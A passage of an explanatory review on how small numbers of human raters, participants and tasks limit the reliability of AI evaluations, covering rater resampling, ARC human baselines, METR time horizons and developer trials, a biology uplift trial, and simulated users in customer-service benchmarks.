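Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, studies this problem in health research, where a phone or wristband may record thousands of stretches of data from a few dozen people. Alve simulated studies with 20 to 80 participants in which the recordings had no connection with the participants' health. Although every simulated study correctly tested the model on participants held out of training, an analysis that treated each stretch of data as independent found a "significant" result 70–80% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Treating each participant as one observation reduced this to 10–17%. The rate was still above 5% because the usual interval ignores the uncertainty that comes from training the model on so few people. These rates are approximate because each setting had only 40 to 60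 simulation runs.

Alve also analysed real phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression above a standard cut-off. The model identified only one of those seven. Across 1,938 stretches of data it scored 0.636, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.86, so data like these can't show whether the method is useless or rather good.

### Following raters from one text to the next

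The same question arises for people who judge AI systems' output. If a benchmark's raters had been different people, would the same system have won? Few datasets can help to answer this, because it takes many ratings of each text and a record of who gave each one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, use three that have both:

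| Dataset | Texts to rate | Raters | Who rated what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 350 conversations with a chatbot, for safety | 123 | Every rater rated every conversation |
| Stanford toxicity data | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 | The same raters worked through a batch of 20 comments |
| D3code | 4,554 texts, for offensiveness | 4,309, from 21 countries | Raters rated different numbers of texts |

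The researchers built thousands of artificial datasets without recruiting anyone new. They used resampling, which means drawing texts and raters at random from the real data, with repeats allowed. They resampled in different ways and compared the results.

When they ignored who the raters were, they drew some texts and then, separately for each text, some of its ratings. A strict rater might be drawn for one conversation but not the next, so strict and lenient raters largely cancelled out over the whole dataset. When they followed the raters on DICES, they drew a set of people and used those people's ratings for every conversation. If the set included several strict people, the whole artificial dataset was strict, as it would be in a real study with those raters. On the toxicity data, they drew whole batches and then raters within each batch, so a rater's habits affected all the comments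 drawn from that batch.

Each artificial dataset then served as the standard for two imaginary AI models. Model A's answers were another draw of human ratings from the same data. Model B's were the same kind of draw, but with a fixed share of the answers changed at random. A is better by design, so a study with enough ratings should detect the difference. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings at which the p-value fell below 0.05. (The p-value estimates how often two equally good models would show so large a gap by chance.)

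On DICES, with 30% of B's answers changed and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when they followed the raters. Both are below 0.05, so the conclusion would have been the same. The consequences were larger on the toxicity data, and on DICES when the two models were closer together:

| Dataset and measure | B's answers changed | Ratings needed, raters ignored | Ratings needed, raters followed |
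|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, average error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, F1 | 20% | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The fivefold increase on the toxicity data is approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold. The variance formula predicts an increase, since adding texts does not average out the habits of the people who rate all of them.

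The toxicity result does not show that giving different batches to different raters is a mistake. Both figures in each row describe the same data, and the larger one accounts for something already present in that data. Pandita and colleagues did not compare batching with having one group rate everything. They analysed D3code only with the raters' identities ignored, so D3code provides no evidence on this point.

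The imaginary models are also simplified. Model B makes its errors at random, but a real model might be consistently wrong about one kind of text or suit some raters much better than others.

### More texts or more ratings of each text

A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 texts rated once each or 100 texts rated ten times each. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that the better choice depends on how the team will score the models. They fitted a statistical model to each of several real datasets, generated artificial ratings from it, and compared an almost perfect AI model with a slightly worse one.

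One of their measures was the average error. For each text, they took the distance between the AI model's average rating and the average human rating, then averaged these distances over all the texts. At a fixed budget, this measure worked better with more ratings per text, in some cases up to 100.

For example, suppose that people's ratings of a given comment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A perfect AI model produces ratings with the same distribution, while a worse model's ratings are 0.3 points too high on average. With four ratings from people and four from each model, the perfect model has an average error of about 0.56 from chance alone, and the worse model has one of about 0.61. With 100 ratings from each, the errors are about 0.11 and 0.30. The gap between the models grows from 0.05 to 0.19 because chance no longer hides most of it. The team could rate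 only a twenty-fifth as many comments for the same money, but in this example the clearer gap more than makes up for that.

Another measure was the share of texts on which one model came closer to the human average than the other. Homan and colleagues found that adding texts improved this measure more than adding ratings to each text. Suppose the two models' errors on a text are 0.10 and 0.12, so the first model wins. Further ratings might change the errors to 0.11 and 0.12, but the first model would still win and the measure would stay the same. Paying for ratings of another text instead would have added a comparison.

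Pandita and colleagues also found that the best number of ratings per item depends on the measure, as well as on the data. On the toxicity data, one rating per comment was best for accuracy. For average error, the best number was nine when they ignored the raters' identities and 20 when they tracked who gave each rating. On DICES, tracking the raters raised the best number for average error from 40 to 100, but the best number for accuracy was 40 either way.

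*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It examines how often two repetitions of a study would rank the same systems in the same order. At a fixed budget, rating $n$ documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating $n/2$ documents twice each. But this experiment compares only one rating with two, and it is designed to rank systems, not to measure how closely a model matches the spread of human opinion. The result is a good reason to rate more documents if a team wants only a ranking, but a team studying disagreement about what is offensive needs many ratings of each text.

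All of this work uses many more ratings than evaluations usually collect. Homan and colleagues estimate that, when the measure is average error, even a study with 1,000 texts needs at least 25 ratings of each, or 25,000 in total. A typical published evaluation of long machine-written texts has three raters and 170 texts, which would give about 500 ratings if every rater judged every text. The estimate applies to small differences between models, and a study could detect a large difference with fewer ratings.

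### Ratings per text and the number of raters

A study with five ratings per text could have five raters or thousands. In the toxicity data, each comment has five ratings, and 17,280 people rated comments across the dataset. Each DICES conversation has about 25 times as many ratings, but the dataset has only 123 raters.

Suppose a team wants five ratings for each of 200 texts. Five people could rate all 200, or fifty people could rate 20 each. Both plans collect 1,000 ratings. If raters' general strictness has a standard deviation of half a point, it adds an error of about 0.22 points to the overall average with five people and about 0.07 with fifty. In a comparison of two systems on the same texts, general strictness cancels. But raters also differ in how much they favor one system over the other, and the error from that would be about three times as large with five people as with fifty.

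In their calculations, Homan and colleagues treat every rating as independent. They say this suits a large pool in which nobody rates more than one text. In such a pool, their 25,000 ratings would come from 25,000 people. A team that asked 25 people to rate all 1,000 texts would have the same number of ratings but less information about how other raters would judge the models.

Resampling can also hide the problem when there are few raters. Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five of its 123 raters and repeated the analysis. The p-values then resembled those for the toxicity data, where significant results had seemed to need relatively few ratings. The researchers suggest that the small number of raters may be the cause in both cases. A computer can draw 100 ratings of a comment that only five people rated, but those ratings repeat the same five opinions. The totals of 500 to 5,000 ratings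 for the toxicity data may therefore be too low for a team that plans to recruit new raters.

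## Well-known results that rested on few people or tasks

Measuring again with new people or new tasks is a stronger check than resampling. Researchers have done this for human scores on a set of visual puzzles, a popular measure of the length of tasks AI can handle, AI's effect on programmers' speed, and AI's usefulness to beginners in a biology laboratory.

### Human scores on the ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The public collection has 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles.

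An early estimate put human accuracy on the ARC benchmark at 83.8%, based on only 40 of the training tasks, chosen semi-randomly. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 1,729 people on all 800 training and evaluation tasks. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most participants five random tasks with three attempts at each. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 tried each evaluation task. The average score was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set.

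Part of the fall from 83.8% to 76.2% could be luck in the choice of the 40 tasks. Success rates on the 400 training tasks have a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so the average over a random 40 would typically be off by about three points. The fall of 7.6 points is more than twice that, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. Other causes may be that the original tasks were not chosen fully at random and that the larger study added many new participants, but LeGris and colleagues don't separate these causes.

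The 12-point gap between the two sets is almost certainly because the evaluation tasks are harder. Participants came from the same marketplace and did worse on the evaluation tasks, even though they spent longer on them (6 minutes 39 seconds on average, against 4 minutes 19 seconds).

Dropouts complicate the comparison, because 242 of 946 people left the evaluation study early, compared with 90 of 783 in the training study. LeGris and colleagues recalculated both averages, counting every missing answer first as a failure and then as a success. The training average stayed between 73.3% and 77.2% and the evaluation average between 55.9% and 68.9%, so dropouts cannot account for the gap. These ranges allow for missing answers but not for the choice of participants, so they are not confidence intervals.

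### "Solved by someone" and the average score

LeGris and colleagues also report that 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. This is compatible with an average of 64.2% because a group has many chances to solve each task. If half of all people can solve a task, the detection formula gives a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten people solves it. If only a quarter can, the chance is still 94%. With three people, the chances would be 88% and 58%. Recruiting more people pushes the "solved by someone" score towards 100% but does not systematically change the average.

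The 98.8% figure describes an imaginary team that submits the right answer whenever any member has found it. No participant scored 98.8%, since most saw only five tasks. The figure is useful for checking that a puzzle is solvable at all. The average is the score to expect from a person drawn from the pool, but individuals varied widely. On the evaluation set, 34% of participants solved every task they tried and 17% solved none. An AI system that scored 80% on that set would be well above the average participant and well below the imaginary team.

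The number of attempts also affects the score. People solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on their first attempt, 16 percentage points less than after three. This gap is larger than the one between the training and evaluation sets.

The latest version of the benchmark, the collection of games without instructions, uses a different kind of human test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested people in person in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Participants received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had varied occupations, and the foundation did not select them for special skills, but all of them could get to a testing centre in San Francisco on a weekday. The foundation also excluded sessions in which people rushed from game to game with little effort.

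The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of its ten players completed every level. Developers revised games that failed this test. The headline finding that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from this selection rule and is weak evidence of how many games a typical person could finish. A game that only one person in five could finish would pass the test 62% of the time, and one that only one in ten could finish would pass 26% of the time. Many of the games were solved by six or more people.

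Scores for AI systems depend on how many actions people needed. For each level, the foundation sets a human baseline, which is the upper median of the action counts of people who completed it. If four or five people finished, that is the third-lowest count. The foundation divides the baseline by the AI system's number of actions and squares the result. Suppose four people finish a level in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 60, and an AI system that needs 120 actions scores 25%. If the third person had taken 72 actions instead, the same system would have scored 36%. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it represents a typical finisher rather than a typical participant.

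This sensitivity hardly mattered when the benchmark came out in spring 2026, because the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, and doubling every human baseline could have raised that score to at most 2%. The sensitivity matters much more for a system close to the human level.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives each task a length, which is the time a skilled person needs for it, and has each AI system attempt the task several times. It then fits a curve to the results:

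$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the system's chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task, since task length is the time a person takes.

METR's famous chart of models' time horizons by release date shows the horizons doubling every six or seven months. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often suggest that AI could soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The data are much narrower than that claim, since the original study used about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research.

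#### Who supplied the times

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who did the tasks to provide human completion times are contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. Because they have never seen the project, METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

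*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

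METR found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. If four people succeed at a task and their errors are independent, their combined time is usually within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length.

Noise of this kind tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Because there are more short tasks than long ones, a task recorded as taking 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that got slow workers or a high estimate than a longer task that got fast workers. This inflates the horizons of the most capable systems.

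#### How wide the intervals are

Estimates of individual models' horizons are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the intervals, but they soon widened again as models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

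METR calculates the intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then the AI systems' attempts. It does not resample the people, so it treats every task length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. The choice of tasks is therefore a much larger source of random error than the small number of timings, as METR also concludes.

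Systematic errors can be much larger, because averaging over more tasks does not remove them. METR and ErnestScribbler tried several changes to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available (about 15%) | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%; most models change by 5–10% |
| Cap every task length at eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
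| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |

In the first row, Opus 4.6's estimate falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the analysis no longer includes a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. The fourth row concerns METR's choice to leave out failed attempts because contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. Some failures, however, do mean that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest.

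#### Why the trend is more secure than the horizons

METR argues that errors in the human times barely affect the rate of growth. If every recorded time were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend only slightly, because the lengths span a range of roughly 10,000 to one, or about 13.3 doublings. If the times were correct for the shortest tasks and the error grew steadily until the longest tasks were recorded at twice their true length, the horizons would really have doubled 12.3 times over that range, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than the estimate. In METR's own test, adding independent noise to the human times also had little effect.

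ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the argument, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The data needed to test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors were not available. If METR did, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests.

The argument is also weaker for short periods. A rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year is four doublings, or one every three months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people 8 hours, there were only three doublings, one every four months. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

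Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in human time represents the same increase in difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale. When they allowed the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to curve, their model predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but they question how to interpret that growth. Timing the same tasks with more people would not answer their criticism.

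#### From software tasks to other work

The strongest recent criticism is about tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another index of AI capability, and the companies may define success differently, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But both ratios are far larger than the factor of 2.3 between fast and slow contractors. A likelier explanation than contractor speed is that METR's tasks are self-contained and checkable by computer, while real work is often neither.

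METR already knew that horizons depend heavily on the type of work. It had earlier measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the original series of points ended that month. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and capabilities on checkable tasks are still improving exponentially.

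In one of the open-ended tasks, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, though newer models reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such tasks are closer to research work and have reduced METR's reliance on tasks that a computer can check, but their scores depend on the judgement of a new, narrow pool of raters at one organisation.

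### Programmers with and without AI

METR has also run randomised trials in which programmers work with AI. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers listed jobs they planned to do on their own projects in early 2025, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. On average, jobs took 19% longer with AI. This result came from a few people working on code they already knew well, so it may not hold for programmers in general.

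In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers and more than 800 jobs, though the effective sample size is smaller because each developer supplied many of them. METR (2026) reports the results separately for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and the 47 new ones:

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
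| 10 returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' interval is 47 points wide and the new developers' is 24. There were about a fifth as many returning developers, which by itself would make their interval roughly 2.2 times as wide, so the number of developers can explain most of the difference. Both intervals in the later trial include zero, so neither group alone provides clear evidence of a speedup.

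The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the two estimates were independent, a difference that large would have a p-value of about 0.02. They are not fully independent because ten developers contributed to both, but this overlap makes it less likely that the change comes only from recruiting a different sort of programmer. Better tools and more practice with them are the obvious explanation, though the mix of tasks may have changed too.

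#### Who refused to work without AI

METR calls the new data an unreliable guide to the size of the speedup. By late 2025, more developers were declining to take part or leaving because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI. They probably expected large benefits from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept working without AI. In the terms of Meng's identity, taking part had become correlated with the effect METR wanted to measure.

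In surveys, 30–50% of the developers who stayed told METR that they had held back some jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back jobs that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the other five, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back four of the jobs that AI would speed up, the six left in the trial take an average of 9.2 hours with AI, a saving of only 8%. Random assignment still gives the right answer for those six jobs, but not for all ten.

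Some developers also failed to finish jobs after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those jobs. This is a different fault because it affects the comparison between work with and without AI. If the abandoned jobs were the longest, work without AI would look quicker than it should, and AI would seem less helpful.

The trial also had measurement problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. Others produced work of different quality when they used AI, or chose different kinds of tasks for it.

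METR thinks that AI was speeding up these developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that the new estimates probably understate the benefit, since most of the known selection effects would lower them. The size of the missing benefit can't be estimated from the data, because the people and tasks needed to measure it are absent. METR also warns against using developers' own impressions instead, which were unreliable in its first trial.

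The difference between −18% for returning developers and −4% for new ones has no clear explanation. The new group worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, so the difference could come from the people, the tasks, or both. The two intervals also overlap heavily, so the true effects could be the same.

METR's proposed remedies have drawbacks. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also lead them to hold back fewer tasks. But it would drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI, and it would make a real effect harder to detect.

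### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Trials of whether AI helps people with hazardous biology also began with small groups. OpenAI published one of the first, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, in January 2024. The study recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Within each group, it compared 25 people who could use only the internet with 25 who could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Raters scored the participants' written answers to questions out of ten.

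Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The data support "mild" better than they support "at most mild". A trial with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as large, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

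In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The participants did practical work in a laboratory rather than writing answers, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core set of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.76).

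These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the main result of a trial with 153 participants depends on nine successes. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripling it.

The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five that Hong and colleagues measured. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is good evidence against a very large benefit on such tasks, but it does not show that AI gave no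 help.

The laboratory trial had more participants than OpenAI's, but it was too different to count as a repeat. Its participants were beginners instead of experts and students, the work was practical instead of written, and the AI models were more than a year newer. Any of these differences could change the effect of AI, and comparing the two trials can't show which ones did. The results don't clearly conflict, since both are compatible with a modest benefit.

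The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable, so the size of the benefit may have changed. A new trial with the same main outcome would need far more people, about 320 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

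## Whether simulated users can stand in for missing participants

Few benchmark teams can recruit hundreds of people, and even fewer can do it again for every new model. Many therefore use simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. Simulated users are cheap, always available, and can attempt the same task hundreds of times. But they provide evidence about people only if their conversations turn out much as conversations with people would. In 2026, two research groups tested this by giving a well-known benchmark's tasks to real people.

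### How a language model plays the customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test, which can look up and change database records and has to follow the company's rules.

The customer model gets a written instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money. According to the instruction, Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief". At each turn, the model reads the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes the next message. When Davis has nothing more to ask, the model writes a stop signal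 and software scores the result. The agent passes only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the facts Davis asked for.

Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote any ambiguous instructions to ensure that each task had only one correct outcome. Real customers often contact a shop before they have decided what they want, so this rewriting removes some of the difficulty of serving them. Repeating one instruction, like giving one participant extra attempts, also shows nothing about how other customers would fare.

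*T1-Bench* (2026), which covers several kinds of customer service, uses the same design. It pairs an agent with a simulated customer and runs without human participants.

### Customers from four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed. They then gave each participant four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do.

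The study had eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22. Six groups were American, with three age bands of white speakers of Standard American English and three of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
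| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Dialect may not be the whole cause, because the groups also differed in race. The differences between countries were not significant, but the study could easily have missed modest ones, because with about 160 attempts per country, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two countries is roughly 11 points.

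The calibration error measures how badly the simulation predicts success with people. If $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is its success rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

Suppose a benchmark has three levels with equal numbers of attempts:

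| Difficulty | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The calibration error is (20 + 20 + 5)/3 = 15 points, although the overall success rates, 53% and 52%, are almost the same. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but not in the calibration error. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern for speakers of Standard American English. The way they chose tasks made the simulated average exactly 50%, and the human average was 50.6%, but the calibration error was 11.7 points.

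Small groups also inflate the measured error. Forty people make about 27 attempts at each level, and when the true success rate is near 50%, the rate observed in 27 attempts is off by about 8 points on average. Even a perfect simulator would therefore appear to be off by several points. This makes the difference between 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for young Indians less certain than it looks. The contrast between the two dialects is more certain because each figure comes from at least 100 people.

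On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this gap comes from the design. The agent's success rate with people could not be lower than zero, and a task on which it succeeds one time in five on average still has a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The design does not explain this second gap, but the gap is based on only three tasks.

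Conversations with simulated and human users also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations from each group. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. A developer who saw only the simulations might spend too much time fixing the agent's mistakes and too little helping customers who misunderstand it.

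Results also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Updating the simulated customer could therefore make an agent appear to improve by about nine points.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used all 165 shop and airline tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They recruited 451 Americans in three batches, each of which covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the customer on the same tasks.

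The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The researchers call this an "easy mode". GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and to complain less.

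Each simulator received a similarity score from 0 to 100, which is the average of six parts:

- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- how much information the customer gives, and how early
- how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt
- signs of frustration, blame or a change of plan
- agreement on success rates, which is 100 minus the calibration error in points
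- agreement between the simulator's ratings of the conversation and people's

For the first four, the researchers compare how often people and the simulator do something by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or 48%, for politeness, but only 7% for short messages.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the batches with one another, so that is a more realistic target than 100. The largest shortfall was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

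A simulator with a low overall score can still give accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between batches of people, compared with 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. For a benchmark that reports only success rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be the better choice despite its unnatural style. Some of its advantage may be luck, since the best of 31 simulators on any one measure will usually look better than it is.

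Success rates leave out much of what people thought of the agent. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some participants probably overlooked a wrong change to an order, and others may have been happy with an outcome that the software did not allow. A simulator can therefore reproduce the pass rate without showing whether customers would be satisfied.

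### How far the two studies agree

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones, while Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly overestimates success overall. These results conflict less than they seem to. The first study's simulation also overestimated success overall, averaging 50% across all 18 tasks compared with 45.2% with Americans. By design, a sixth of that study's tasks always failed in simulation, so underestimation on hard tasks counted heavily in its results. The second study used every task and defined difficulty by the average over all simulators, so no single simulator had a success rate of exactly zero on its hardest tasks. The studies also used different agents, and GPT-5.2 may depend less than GPT-4o on a cooperative customer.

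The two studies share several weaknesses. Most participants were crowd workers acting out someone else's goal. A person pretending to return an air purifier loses nothing if the refund goes to the wrong card, and may argue less or give up sooner than a real customer. All the conversations were in English and about customer service, and both agents are now well behind the leading models.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had played their role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the filter was more likely to reject confused or careless people, the human success rate of 63.6% is too high, and the real gap between people and simulators is larger.

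Participants in each study talked to only one agent, so neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank agents in the wrong order. A simulator that added ten points to every agent's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues reported a test of six simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. The simulators replayed 351 real sessions in which 348 people, writing in 23 languages, worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. The researchers checked whether each simulator's ranking of the agents matched the ranking based on real users' reactions, whether simulated users as a group behaved like the real group, and whether each simulated user kept the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represented. No simulator was best on all three. The simulator that came closest on rankings was not the most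 faithful to the users, so realistic behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether a simulator ranks agents correctly.

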